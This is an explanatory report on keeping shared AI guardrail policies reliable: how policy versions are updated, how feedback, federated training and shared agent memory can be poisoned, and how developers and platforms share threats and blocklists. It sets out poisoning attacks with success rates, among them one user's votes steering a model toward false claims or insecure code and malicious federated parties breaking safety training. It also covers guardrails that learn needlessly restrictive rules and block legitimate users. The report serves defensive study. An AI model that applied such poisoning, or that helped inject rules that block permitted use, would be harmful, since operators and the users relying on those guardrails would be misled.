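When a policy doesn't settle a question, the model's own tendencies may determine the answer. One team at ROOST's December 2025 hackathon tested whether gpt-oss-safeguard would call controversial statements "good" when it had no policy to follow. A community could run the same test on subjects its members often argue about. If the model shows a strong preference on a subject, the policy should probably address it explicitly.

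### One self-harm policy in two communities

Suppose a charity publishes a policy on messages about self-harm. Version 1 contains a rule, a definition and an exception:

- **Rule:** Block messages that encourage self-harm, mention a method or ask for one.
- **Definition:** A method is a way of causing an injury.
- **Exception:** Allow people to describe their own recovery if they don't mention a method.

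A school uses this text unchanged for its homework chatbot. A recovery forum finds it too strict, because members often need to mention what they used to do. The forum edits the exception so that people describing their own recovery may mention methods they used.

A few months later, the charity learns that people are exchanging advice on hiding injuries from their families. It publishes version 2, which changes only the definition of a method to "a way of causing *or hiding* an injury". The table shows how a guard that followed the text exactly would treat three messages.

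| Message | Version 1 | Version 1 with forum's edit | Version 2 | Version 2 with forum's edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A woman describes her recovery and names the way she used to hurt herself | Block | Allow | Block | Allow |
| A man describes his recovery and explains how he hid fresh injuries | Allow | Allow | Block | Allow |
| Someone asks how to cover old scars at a swimming lesson | Allow | Allow | Block | Block |

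If the school installs version 2 automatically, it gets the new protection at once. It also starts blocking a reasonable question from a pupil who wants to go swimming. The charity probably didn't intend this, but its new definition doesn't distinguish a fresh injury from an old scar.

The forum does worse. It edited the exception and the charity edited the definition, so ordinary software can combine the two edits without reporting a conflict. But the forum's exception allows members to mention methods, and methods now include ways of hiding injuries, so the combined policy still allows the advice that version 2 was meant to stop. It also repeats version 2's mistake of blocking the question about scars.

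If the forum keeps version 1, its exception still works as its members expect, but the advice on hiding injuries stays up until the forum writes its own rule. A fixed version is predictable, though the people who chose it have to watch for new dangers themselves, which volunteers may not have time to do.

### Whether to follow updates or keep a fixed version

For most communities, it seems best to keep a fixed version in use and test each revision before accepting it. The operator can run the revision in shadow mode and read only the messages on which the two versions' results differ. If they differ on 1% of 5,000 messages, a moderator has only 50 to read. The operator should also run the old version twice. If the two runs differ on 20 messages, some of the 50 differences may be due to chance rather than the revision.

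OpenAI's teen policies come with test cases that developers can run before they use an edited version. They help developers find accidental changes, but their labels follow OpenAI's original rules, so if a community relaxes an exception on purpose, the test will count the change as a mistake. The recovery forum would need to relabel the affected cases and add some of its own, including the man's advice and the question about scars.

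The model needs a fixed version as well. A community that runs gpt-oss-safeguard on its own computers can keep the same weights indefinitely. If it sends its policy to a company's hosted model instead, the company may replace the model, which may change the verdicts even if the policy stays the same.

Some parts of a policy go out of date faster than others. The Christchurch Call Foundation's policy includes a list of attacks and attackers to help identify posts that glorify them, and the list in the spring 2026 version ends in March of that year. A site that never updated the list could miss praise for a later attacker. The site could accept new names promptly and still review changes to the rules before adopting them. Even the names need some care, because the foundation notes that not everyone on its list has faced terrorism charges, and it recommends using such lists only as one signal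 among several.

The charity could make this easier by explaining briefly with every revision which messages it expects the guard to treat differently. It could also offer the forum's exception as an option that each community can turn on, so the school could leave it off. The charity would then test the exception against every new definition before publishing the definition.

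## Poisoned feedback and poisoned contributions

The charity and the recovery forum in the last example both wanted their policy to work. Other contributors may want a guardrail to fail.

Some poisoners want the guardrail to allow what it should block. A fraudster might report correct refusals as mistakes until the guardrail lets his messages through. Others want it to block legitimate use. A company could report a rival's product pages as scams, and a political group could do the same to a critic's articles. Reviewers may be more likely to accept false reports of this second kind, because they often choose the stricter rule when unsure.

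Blocking can go as far as denial of service. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025), in *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, report that an attacker with access to a ChatGPT model's fine-tuning could make it refuse 78% of users' requests with 20 poisoned examples. An operator would notice a failure on that scale almost at once, but a rule that blocks only one rival's pages could go unnoticed for months.

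A guardrail can also become too strict without any attacker. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a defence that learned restrictive rules after misclassifying harmless behaviour as harmful.

Tests with random errors, such as the flipped labels in LiSA's evaluation, are a poor guide to deliberate poisoning, because an attacker would make all their false reports about one subject.

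### One user's votes

Many chatbots let users vote answers up or down, and companies use some of these votes to train later versions. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one ordinary user could exploit this. The attacker can only write prompts and vote, but can steer the model towards a false statement and vote for it when it appears. If the company trains on those votes, every user gets the changed model.

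The study simulated this with a small open model, Zephyr-7B-beta, and 2,000 rated answers, 200 of them from the attacker. The attack raised the share of multiple-choice questions in which the model chose a false claim about an invented animal from 5% to between 51% and 65%, depending on the version of the attack. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 80.7%. The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a company that checked only general ability would have missed the attack.

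The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. At most settings, its answers reverted to what it had learned before the attack. Even when the attacker supplied half of 10,000 training examples, only 16% of the model's answers contained the false content. The exception was insecure code, where the original 200 poisoned examples led the model to write the attacker's chosen security flaw in 60% of open-ended tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that making a model prefer something it can already do is easier than teaching it a new fact.

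The training method seems to matter too. The main results used a method that learns from single votes. With another common method, which learns from pairs of answers, the study reports a figure of only 11% on multiple-choice questions. It calls the two effects comparable, but the numbers don't support that.

A large volume of honest feedback offered little protection. When the attacker supplied 100 examples and honest users supplied 10,000, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. This is probably because honest votes on topics such as recipes or holiday plans don't counteract the attacker's examples, which all push the model in one direction.

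This experiment attacked a model trained on people's preferences, not a guardrail. GPT-5 produced the attacker's chosen statement 43% of the time when given the study's prompts, but only small open models were trained on the poisoned votes. Honest votes on other subjects can't cancel false ones, and this weakness probably also affects any guard model trained directly on user feedback. A guard also chooses between a few verdicts, so its task is more like the multiple-choice questions, where the attack worked best, than like open-ended writing.

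In Sangfor's adaptive guardrail, staff confirm a threat before training starts, so an attacker would have to deceive them first. LiSA, another adaptive guardrail, never changes the guard's weights, but an attacker might need far fewer than 100 reports, since five that agree can activate a broad rule if none contradicts it. Hillel and colleagues tested no defence. Researchers have begun to attack adaptive safeguards directly. *Rapid Poison* (2026), for example, presents poisoning attacks on a framework called Rapid Response.

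### Malicious parties in federated training

A malicious party in federated learning has more power than a voter because it controls its own training data. Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024) demonstrated such an attack early on with Llama 2 in *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*. Ten parties trained a chatbot together, and three of them trained on harmful questions paired with harmful answers. The attackers needed no access to the coordinator or to anyone else's data.

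The table shows the share of answers to dangerous requests that an automated judge rated safe. In one version the attackers took their data from a public collection, and in the other a language model wrote it.

| Method | Public attack data | Generated attack data |
|---|---|---|
| No attackers | 66.2% | 66.2% |
| Plain averaging | 26.0% | 11.4% |
| Median | 23.9% | 13.7% |
| Krum | 27.9% | 16.7% |
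| Plain averaging, then safety training by the coordinator | 84.2% | 83.1% |

The median and Krum are forms of robust averaging, which limits the influence of unusual updates, and Krum does this by favouring updates that lie close to the others. Neither helped much. Ye and colleagues explain that training the model to answer harmful questions and training it to answer ordinary ones both teach it to reply directly and in detail, so the updates from the two kinds of party look alike. The chatbot's helpfulness score also barely changed, falling from 4.19 to 4.14 in one case and staying the same in the other.

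The coordinator probably made things worse by using three of the ten parties, picked at random, in each round. The chance that at least two of the three were malicious is 22 in 120, or about 18%. In those rounds the attackers were the majority, so they could control the median.

The successful defence repaired the model without identifying the malicious parties. After the last round, the coordinator trained the finished model on 1,000 examples written by an outside language model. These paired harmful questions with safe answers and ordinary questions with helpful ones. When the damaged model wrote its own examples, the share of safe answers recovered only to about 73%. The same repair should work on a guard model if the coordinator has good labelled cases, but it would replace the parties' judgement with the coordinator's wherever the two differ.

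### Detecting malicious updates

In *Safe-FedLLM*, Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the attackers. Before federated training begins, the coordinator simulates honest and malicious parties and trains a small classifier to tell their updates apart. During federated training, the classifier estimates how likely each update is to be malicious, and the coordinator gives suspicious parties less weight in the average.

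When three of ten parties were malicious, Llama 3.1's share of safe answers fell from 75.8% to 14.8%. The best of seven robust averaging methods raised it only to 20.6%, while Safe-FedLLM restored it to 77.1%. When half the parties were malicious, the share was 7.7% with plain averaging and 75.4% with Safe-FedLLM. Training took 3% longer with Safe-FedLLM.

These figures come from the strongest of three versions. The classifier becomes less reliable over many rounds because honest updates change as the shared model changes. In the strongest version, each party therefore trains a second copy only for the classifier to examine, and this copy never enters the shared model. This doubles the memory needed for training. It also relies on the attacker to follow the procedure, since an attacker could train its own second copy on harmless data.

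The penalty for suspicion is steep. A party's weight in a round is multiplied by

(1 − ρ)⁷

where ρ is the share of its training steps that the classifier flags. Each party takes ten steps per round. If the classifier wrongly flags one of an honest party's ten steps, the multiplier is 0.9⁷, or 0.48, so the party loses about half its influence. Three flagged steps leave it with 8%.

Tao and colleagues list several limits. The classifier works only if the parties start from the same random settings that the coordinator used in its simulation, and each base model needs its own classifier. The classifier also learned from different examples in the same collections of harmful data that the attackers used, so the test doesn't show how well the method would detect an unfamiliar attack. With a guard model, a malicious party would label harmful cases as safe, and its update might look much like one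 from an honest party with a lenient policy.

### Harmful data from honest parties

A party can do similar damage without meaning to, as Noh and Baek's experiment showed. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this unintended data poisoning in *FedDetox*. They trained a small chatbot across ten parties, using data that was about 40% harmful. The attack success rate on a standard set of dangerous requests rose from 10.8% before training to 30.8% after.

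Their remedy runs on each party's own device, where a model with 25 million parameters, trained to imitate Llama Guard 3, checks every question before the chatbot trains on it. If the model flags a question, the software pairs that question with a refusal and marks the original answer as the one to avoid. This lowered the success rate to 14.0%. Deleting the flagged examples lowered it only to 25.6%, so most of the benefit came from teaching the chatbot to refuse. The chatbot still answered 94.4% of harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones.

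The experiment probably exaggerates the problem. Zhu and colleagues created some of the harmful data by swapping the labels in a public dataset where people had marked the better of two answers. Careless parties would have some bad records but would rarely prefer the worse answer so consistently.

The filter could also cause harm. It classifies only the question, so if it flagged a patient's question about an overdose, it would treat a nurse's careful reply as an answer to avoid. Every party uses the same filter, so one central model determines what counts as harmful in everyone's private data. If a community with different standards contributed its records, the filter could turn them into training examples that contradict the community's own policy.

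### Poisoned memory shared between agents

Shared memories can spread poison without any training. One agent writes a poisoned note, the system copies it to a common store, and another agent relies on it days later. A guardrail that checks only current messages misses the poison because the original conversation is already over.

*MAPLE-Guard* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, August 2026) described a defence that checks each note at four points: when an agent writes it, when an agent retrieves it, when the system moves it from private to shared memory, and when a different agent reuses it. At the first three points, the system calculates a risk score from signs such as where the note came from and whether it tells the reader which answer to choose. At the fourth, it checks whether the second agent has permission to see the note and whether an earlier check has disabled it.

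The experiments used groups of eight agents, three of them hostile. The hostile agents could write notes through ordinary work or place them directly in a store they could reach, but they couldn't alter other agents' private memories. In one test, groups completed 88.4% of tasks correctly with all four checks and 65.0% with only the retrieval check. With all four checks, 0.1% of honest agents' answers drew on a poisoned note and failed, compared with 21.6% with only the retrieval check.

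On another benchmark, Xiong and colleagues removed one check at a time. Task success fell most, from 73.6% to 60.0%, when they removed the check on the move from private to shared memory.

The agents in these tests used memory to do their work, not to store a guardrail's policy. Still, the result supports carefully checking a lesson from one operator before adding it to a shared library, as in the expert review proposed for CAITLYN.

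MAPLE-Guard depends on information that an operator may lack. After each task, the test software reported whether the answer was correct, and MAPLE-Guard used this to adjust its trust in the notes involved. Without that feedback, success in the first test fell from 88.4% to 67.7%, barely above the result for the retrieval check alone. MAPLE-Guard also needs reliable records of where each note came from. Its risk score relies on fixed phrases and rules, and the attackers in the tests didn't know about the guard, so someone who studied it might well be able to word a note to pass.

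Results also varied between settings. On a benchmark of attacks through tools, groups using one model completed 33.3% of tasks under MAPLE-Guard and 60.5% under PIGuard, an existing filter. With 30 agents, MAPLE-Guard reduced the share of damaged answers only from 26.5% to 23.2%.

### What a median throws away

Robust averaging did badly in both federated experiments, but it does stop crude attacks. Suppose five parties train a guard, and their updates to one weight are 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.2 and 5. The coordinator can combine these updates in several ways.

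| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean | 1.12 |
| Mean after dropping the highest and lowest | 0.17 |
| Median | 0.2 |
| Mean with each update capped at 0.5 | 0.22 |

If the fifth party is an attacker, the median works well because it would still be 0.2 if he sent 5,000 instead of 5.

Suppose instead that the fifth party is the recovery forum, and that raising this weight makes the guard more likely to let people describe their past self-harm. The forum has thousands of such messages, all correctly labelled under its own policy. The five numbers are the same, so the median is still 0.2 and the forum's evidence has almost no effect. No formula that uses only these numbers can distinguish the forum from the attacker.

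Ye and colleagues saw something similar in a test with a wider mix of data, where Krum gave two honest parties a weight of zero. Safe-FedLLM examines more than the size of an update, but it too judges a party by whether its update resembles those the coordinator has already classed as honest.

A median favours the side with more parties, which isn't always the side with more examples. In the earlier example of three communities that disagreed about a reclaimed slur, two small communities with 1,000 examples each would outvote one with 8,000. The result therefore depends on who counts as a party, and an attacker who registers five accounts alongside the four ordinary parties would control the median completely.

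A cap on each update seems fairer than a median for a guard that serves varied communities. The other four updates average 0.15, and adding the forum's update, capped at 0.5, raises the average to 0.22. An attacker could move it by the same amount, but no further. The coordinator could also ask about an unusual update. The forum could explain its policy and label a set of invented cases, and the coordinator might then give it a written exception or its own final layer. An attacker could invent a policy too, but would have to defend it to a person.

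### Encryption hides the evidence

These defences need to see each party's update, but the encryption that keeps training text from a curious coordinator reveals only the total.

In the example, the coordinator would learn only that the five updates add up to 5.6. It could calculate the mean, but not the median. Five honest updates of 1.12 would give the same total, so it couldn't tell that one party was unusual. It also couldn't run Safe-FedLLM's classifier, which works on individual updates. Even if the coordinator could read each update, it couldn't pinpoint the harmful examples behind them from the updates alone without breaching privacy, as Zhu and colleagues point out.

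A cap is more compatible with encryption. In principle, each party can supply a cryptographic proof that its update is below the cap without revealing the update. This would limit crude attacks, but not an attacker who stays under the cap in every round. The coordinator could also reveal totals for small groups. With 100 parties in 20 groups of five, it could take the median of the group averages, and one attacker could spoil only one group. But a total for five parties hides each party's text less well than a total for 100, and an honest minority scattered among the groups would still have little influence on the result.

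The right choice depends on who the parties are. Five hospitals with contracts and known staff have less reason to fear sabotage than leaks of patients' messages, so encryption probably suits them. An open federation that anyone can join has more reason to fear attackers, and perhaps should not train on private messages at all.

### Slowing a poisoner down

If the operator knows who its contributors are, it can count each person once and exclude anyone who has cheated. This works well for companies that share a library. It is harder on a public service, where a member of a recovery forum may have good reason not to report a mistake under her own name. Known contributors can also lie or lose control of their accounts.

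In Hillel and colleagues' experiment, 100 poisoned votes were about 1% of the total, so an alarm triggered by an unusual share of all feedback might miss them. Limiting how many votes one person can cast on one subject would work better. With a limit of five, the attacker would need 20 accounts to cast 100 votes. The same limit would also exclude most of the reports from a conscientious pharmacist who flags 30 wrongly blocked questions about drug doses. An operator could have someone read the extra reports instead of discarding them.

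Before releasing a change, the operator can run held-out tests, using cases that no contributor has supplied or seen. These should include harmless cases as well as harmful ones, or the tests will miss attempts to make the guardrail block too much. Broad tests can still miss a narrow attack. Suppose Sangfor's guard catches 98% of harmful gambling requests, and poisoned data makes it ignore one betting site that accounts for 3% of them. Its F1 score on gambling would fall by about 1.5 points, which is within the 5-point drop that Sangfor's release rule allows. Running the new version in shadow mode would be a more sensitive test, especially if staff look for disagreements that cluster around one company or subject.

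Delaying the release of a change by a week gives reviewers time to find problems, but it also leaves any real gap the change would fix open for that week. If 100 harmful requests a day pass through the gap, 700 get through during the delay. The operator could vary the delay by type of change. A change that blocks a confirmed attack could take effect at once and expire after a few days unless someone renews it, while a change that loosens the guardrail could wait for review. Delay alone achieves little, because a poisoned rule can go unnoticed until the case it was written for arrives.

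An operator with good records can delete a bad rule quickly, but removing the effects of bad updates from trained weights is much harder. If a malicious party joined a federation in round 40 of 100, the coordinator would have to return to the model from round 39 and repeat 61 rounds without that party. It can do this only if it saved the earlier model and the other parties still have their data. Subtracting the bad updates wouldn't be enough, because every later update started from a model that the bad ones had already changed.

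An operator with little money should probably start with identity checks, records and rollback, which also help with honest mistakes. Held-out tests come next, though people must regularly label cases for them. None of these measures guarantees a limit on the damage.

### What a certified bound guarantees

In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) calculate a certificate for some simple systems that learn continuously. The certificate is a limit that an attacker's average long-run damage can't exceed, whatever strategy he uses. Their attacker sees the system's current state after every update and chooses the next false data point accordingly, which makes him stronger than one who prepares all his false data in advance.

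Their simplest case is a system that estimates an average. Leaving out the random noise they sometimes add as a defence, each new data point changes the estimate as follows:

new estimate = (1 − η) × old estimate + η × data point

Here η sets how quickly the system learns. Suppose honest data points average 0.15, an attacker's can be no higher than 5, and each point has a probability ε of coming from him. In the long run, the highest average estimate he can cause is

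(1 − ε) × 0.15 + ε × 5

If ε is 20%, this gives 1.12, the same as the plain mean in the earlier example. If ε is 5%, it gives 0.39. If the system also rejects any value above 0.5, the result is 0.17, so the attacker can barely move the estimate.

The guarantee holds only if someone knows the largest possible value of ε, which an attacker on a public service can raise by opening accounts, and if the system enforces the limit on each data point. Bose and colleagues work out certificates for estimating an average and for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features to reach a verdict. When they poisoned 1% to 5% of the classifiers' data, the attacks they tried always did less damage than the certificate allowed. They also applied the method to a simple model that scores chatbot answers for helpfulness. Some settings of the learning process gave much weaker guarantees than others, so the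 calculation can help an operator choose safer settings, though these usually reduce accuracy.

A certificate that bounds average damage does not rule out a serious local failure. An attacker who can cause errors in at most 1% of cases could still concentrate them all on one community or one kind of fraud. The method allows a separate bound for a chosen group of cases, but in the image tests the bound covered the ordinary mix of cases.

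Bose and colleagues leave deep learning to future work, so their certificates don't cover Sangfor's guard model, a federated language model or rules that a language model writes. Adjusting one numerical cut-off in response to users' reports is much closer to the cases they solved. An operator that does this could use a bound of this kind to decide how far a month of reports may move the cut-off before a person has to approve the change.

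## Threat sharing between AI developers and earlier shared moderation lists

False contributions are easier to deter when contributors know each other and have signed an agreement. The largest American AI developers share information about attacks under these conditions through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit. Their arrangement is less than two years old. Social media companies and volunteer moderators have shared lists of banned files and servers for much longer, so they have had more time to discover how such lists go wrong.

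### What the Forum's members share

In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to tell each other about dangers specific to the most advanced models. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* divides these dangers into flaws, threats and capabilities of concern. Flaws include jailbreaks and data poisoning. Threats are attempts to break into or manipulate a model, and members may share what they know about the people responsible. A capability of concern might be helping someone develop a biological weapon.

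The participating companies are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Participation is voluntary, but the companies may use shared information only for listed safety and security purposes. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), these include testing models, improving defences against known attacks and generating training data to fix known gaps. For example, if OpenAI shared a jailbreak written in classical Chinese, Google DeepMind could write hundreds of similar prompts and train its own guard model on them.

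A company that receives a shared jailbreak still has to build its own defence. This is slower than installing a finished rule from a library like CAITLYN's, but a mislabelled sample probably does less damage, because each recipient can notice the mistake before acting on it. The approach suits companies with large security teams, while a small operator would probably prefer the finished rule.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that protocols were in place for all three categories and that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. It planned to try sharing with companies outside the Forum, starting with other developers of advanced models.

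Outsiders can't verify the Forum's report that sharing has made members' models safer, because it doesn't publish how many jailbreaks members shared, how quickly they fixed them or whether the fixes blocked more legitimate requests. The Forum has good reason to keep jailbreaks that still work secret, but totals would help attackers much less, and the effect on legitimate requests matters to the public. If all six companies tuned their guardrails on the same dual-use data and that data was too strict, a pharmacist refused by one chatbot might get the same refusal from the others.

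### Sharing, reporting and response

The Forum's May 2026 brief separates three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is a continuing, usually voluntary exchange meant to prevent future harm. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority, usually required by law, after an event that meets set criteria. Incident response is the urgent work of containing the harm and repairing the system.

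Suppose a developer discovers a jailbreak that gets its model to explain how to attack a power grid. Sending the prompt to other developers is information sharing. If someone has used the answer in an attack, the developer may have to report the attack to a government agency. Closing the attacker's account and updating the guardrail are part of the response to the incident.

The Forum warns that companies will share less if joining an exchange exposes them to reporting duties. Its members have an interest in narrow duties because they would have to file many of the reports. The concern is still reasonable, since a developer that might be investigated for describing a near miss has a reason not to share it.

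The brief also recommends voluntary sharing of events that may fall below the threshold for formal reporting, such as false positives. A guardrail that wrongly blocks thousands of people a day might therefore never produce a reportable incident. Yet the examples in the Forum's categories include only attacks, attackers and dangerous capabilities. Overblocking could perhaps count as a flaw in a model's "intended functionality", but the Forum would do better to list it explicitly.

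### The American plan for a wider exchange

The US government wants a channel that includes more than these six companies. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI information sharing and analysis centre, or AI-ISAC. Banks, hospitals and water companies already use such centres to warn each other about cyberattacks. Cybersecurity Dive reports that this would be the first dedicated to a technology instead of an industry.

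Progress has been slow. In February 2026, Nick Andersen of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said that officials were still considering a draft memo and had no timeline. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* reports that officials hadn't decided how government and industry would divide leadership, and that they wanted to avoid duplicating private efforts. In April, the think tank FDD (2026) urged the administration to speed up. The centre doesn't appear to have opened by late November.

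*White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) describes Gold Eagle, a narrower government program that began in July and coordinates the repair of software flaws discovered with AI. The White House didn't name the participants, but Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says* reports that they include developers of open-source models. Gold Eagle checks reports of flaws, removes duplicates and helps deliver repairs. It is a poor substitute for sharing jailbreaks, because a software flaw usually has a specific repair, while one jailbreak can be worded in many ways.

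A private proposal comes closer to sharing guardrails themselves. In August, more than 120 organisations in an alliance organised by NVIDIA published plans for the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. Members would report incidents and near misses confidentially. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* reports that SAFE could also publish detection rules and policies that software can apply directly. Under the draft, no single vendor would control the findings.

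| Channel | Participants | What they share | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Six large developers | Jailbreaks, threats and dangerous capabilities | Running |
| AI-ISAC | AI companies, government and other industries | Threats to and from AI systems | Planned |
| Gold Eagle | AI developers, government and essential services | Software flaws discovered with AI | Launched in July |
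| SAFE | Organisations across the industry | Incidents, and possibly rules and policies | Draft published in August |

Sharing has plenty of support in principle. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 experts, who ranked sharing second in importance among ways to improve AI security, but only sixth for value for money. It is harder to settle who bears the legal risk and who gets to join.

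### Liability

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives some legal protection to companies that share warnings about ordinary cyberattacks. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the law expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it. The House has passed a defence bill that would extend it to 2035, but the Senate's version had stalled by early November.

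Renewing the law would help with stolen passwords and malicious software. It would probably help less with prompts that persuade a chatbot to explain a weapon, because the law was written for traditional cybersecurity. Companies may also hesitate to share real attacks if the samples contain users' messages. BinaryShield's fingerprints would reduce the risk of exposing those messages, but recipients couldn't read the attack to work out why it succeeded.

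A White House AI task force is considering some of these problems. At its meeting on 12 November, members discussed national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that they also considered how operators of essential services could disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reports that the task force publicly left out the agency where Andersen works, and that experts warned this could make it harder to cooperate with those operators.

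### Antitrust, and who may join

Competition law makes companies wary of agreements with rivals. In Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, supporters of new legislation argue that this fear already limits the Forum. They cite testimony by its director, Chris Meserole, about distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another company's model. He said members had cautiously discussed how to detect unauthorised distillation, but not how to counter it. The example doesn't concern jailbreaks, which members do share.

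The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill that U.S. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced in July, would protect companies that exchange information and assistance about specified AI dangers. It would also protect agreements between companies to delay a model if they first notified the Justice Department. To rely on the exemption in court, a company would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and almost entirely for security.

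The bill would cover only part of what guardrails do. Its list of dangers includes weapons, serious disruption to essential services and loss of control over AI, so it would protect sharing a jailbreak that produces instructions for a nerve agent. Companies sharing rules about gambling, self-harm or hate speech would generally still have to rely on ordinary competition law. The bill's protection for information sharing also explicitly excludes boycotts. If several companies adopted a false rule that blocked a rival's product pages, they couldn't defend it simply by calling it a security measure.

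Many officials doubt that companies need an antitrust exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, arguing that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety. A joint government statement from 2014 took the same view of sharing technical information about cyberattacks. In The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson objects to companies that ask for an exemption while lobbying for regulations that could keep out new competitors. OpenAI's chief lobbyist also thought the big developers didn't need a waiver to discuss safety.

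The sceptics probably have the better legal argument where companies only exchange attack samples and defensive rules. Just Security accepts that some of this sharing is already lawful, but argues that cautious company lawyers won't approve it quickly and that guidance from federal agencies can't stop private lawsuits or claims under state law. Clear guidance would still be a sensible first step, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) has asked the agencies for it. An agreement to delay new models restricts competition much more seriously, so the case for sharing jailbreaks shouldn't depend on defending such agreements.

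The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) still presented the need for an exemption as an open question on 17 November. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January.

Who can join the Forum matters as much as whether its members are permitted to share. Just Security points out that SpaceXAI and smaller companies are outside it. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects to a small group of companies writing the rules under a waiver. A start-up that sells guardrails may also struggle to compete if its largest rivals get early warning of new jailbreaks and it doesn't. The Forum could admit smaller companies after checking their identity and security, and publish its criteria. Without such checks, an attacker could join to learn which jailbreaks the members had discovered.

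### The shared database of terrorist content

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, or GIFCT, runs the best-known shared list of banned files. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced the database in December 2016. When a member finds a terrorist image or video, its software calculates a fingerprint called a hash, which stays nearly the same if someone resizes or compresses the file. The member adds the hash and a label to the database but doesn't share the file. Other members compare the hash with files on their own services, and each decides what to do about a match.

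Sharing hashes is especially useful when a file spreads quickly. After the March 2019 attack on mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, Facebook removed about 1.5 million videos of the attack in 24 hours, including 1.2 million that it stopped during upload. It shared hashes of more than 800 visually distinct versions, more than a small website could have collected alone.

The number of mistaken entries is much harder to determine, because nobody can tell what a file shows from its hash. GIFCT's 2020 transparency report classed 72% of the database as glorification of terrorist acts. Context matters a great deal in that category, since a news report or evidence of a war crime may contain the same footage as propaganda. Published totals don't show whether the hashes fit GIFCT's definitions. In 2021, the consultancy BSR assessed GIFCT's effect on human rights and recommended that outsiders check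 this.

One bad entry can cause many mistaken removals, as a case at Meta showed. Meta added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to an internal bank of banned images, and its software then automatically removed copies of the cartoon. According to a 2022 decision by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation, 215 people appealed and 98% of them won. Meta still left the cartoon in the bank until the Board took up the case. The Board recommended that Meta review any entry that leads to many successful appeals.

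This happened within one company, which had all the appeals in its own records. If the cartoon had been in a database shared by 20 companies, each might have received about ten appeals and treated them as isolated mistakes.

### The argument over "content cartels"

In *The Rise of Content Cartels* (2020), the legal scholar evelyn douek criticises competing platforms for coordinating what they remove. One company's judgement can look like an industry consensus once others adopt it. A user whose post disappears can't easily tell who made the decision, and the largest platforms' standards spread to smaller ones. She accepts that platforms sometimes need to cooperate, especially when small ones lack resources, but wants much more openness and accountability.

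A GIFCT match doesn't oblige a company to remove anything, which is an important safeguard if the company has enough reviewers. A small website with two moderators might get 500 matches a day. If each match takes two minutes to check, the work will take nearly 17 hours, more than both moderators can do in an eight-hour day, so the website will probably remove matches automatically.

GIFCT has also become an independent organisation with an advisory committee that includes people from governments and civil society. This gives outsiders more influence over its general policies, but it does little to help a journalist whose video disappears from several services, because she still has to appeal to each one.

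### Blocklists among federated servers

Mastodon software lets people run their own small social networks, called servers, which can exchange posts with each other. An administrator can block an entire server if its members are abusive. IFTAS, a non-profit that supports volunteer moderators, suggests several levels of restriction in its *Example Federation Policies*. An administrator can reject only images and other media, hide posts from public timelines while still letting people follow the authors, or cut off all contact.

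Because there are thousands of servers, administrators often share lists of the ones they block. Some people maintain a list by hand and record a reason for each entry. Others combine the blocklists of several trusted servers and keep the entries that enough of them share. This agreement can be misleading, though, because administrators copy each other. Suppose a list includes any server that at least six of ten trusted administrators block. If one of them blocks a small server by mistake and five others import her list, the small server will be included even though only one person reviewed it.

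LiSA has a similar problem when five colleagues report the same misunderstanding. A list's compiler could reduce the problem by counting only administrators who had examined a server themselves, but this would require a record of where each block came from.

People have disputed entries on shared moderation lists. In 2023, The Bad Space, a catalogue of servers, listed some run by queer and trans people, and members of those communities objected. Jhaver, Ghoshal and colleagues (2018) interviewed people affected by shared blocklists on Twitter and reported that many of those listed thought their inclusion was unfair, while people who used the lists valued the protection from harassment.

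A server's administrator can contest its listing by writing to the list's compiler, if they know who that is. Suppose 300 servers use a list and 200 of them update it automatically. Even if the compiler admits the mistake, the blocked server's members may have to contact the administrators of the other 100 one by one. Lifting a full block also doesn't automatically restore the connections between people who followed each other.

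IFTAS recommends that servers publish a clear policy so that members understand when and why an administrator might block another server. It also says that everyone has the right to block anyone for any reason. Volunteers therefore do not have to host abuse or argue with abusers, but a wrongly blocked server has no right to an explanation.

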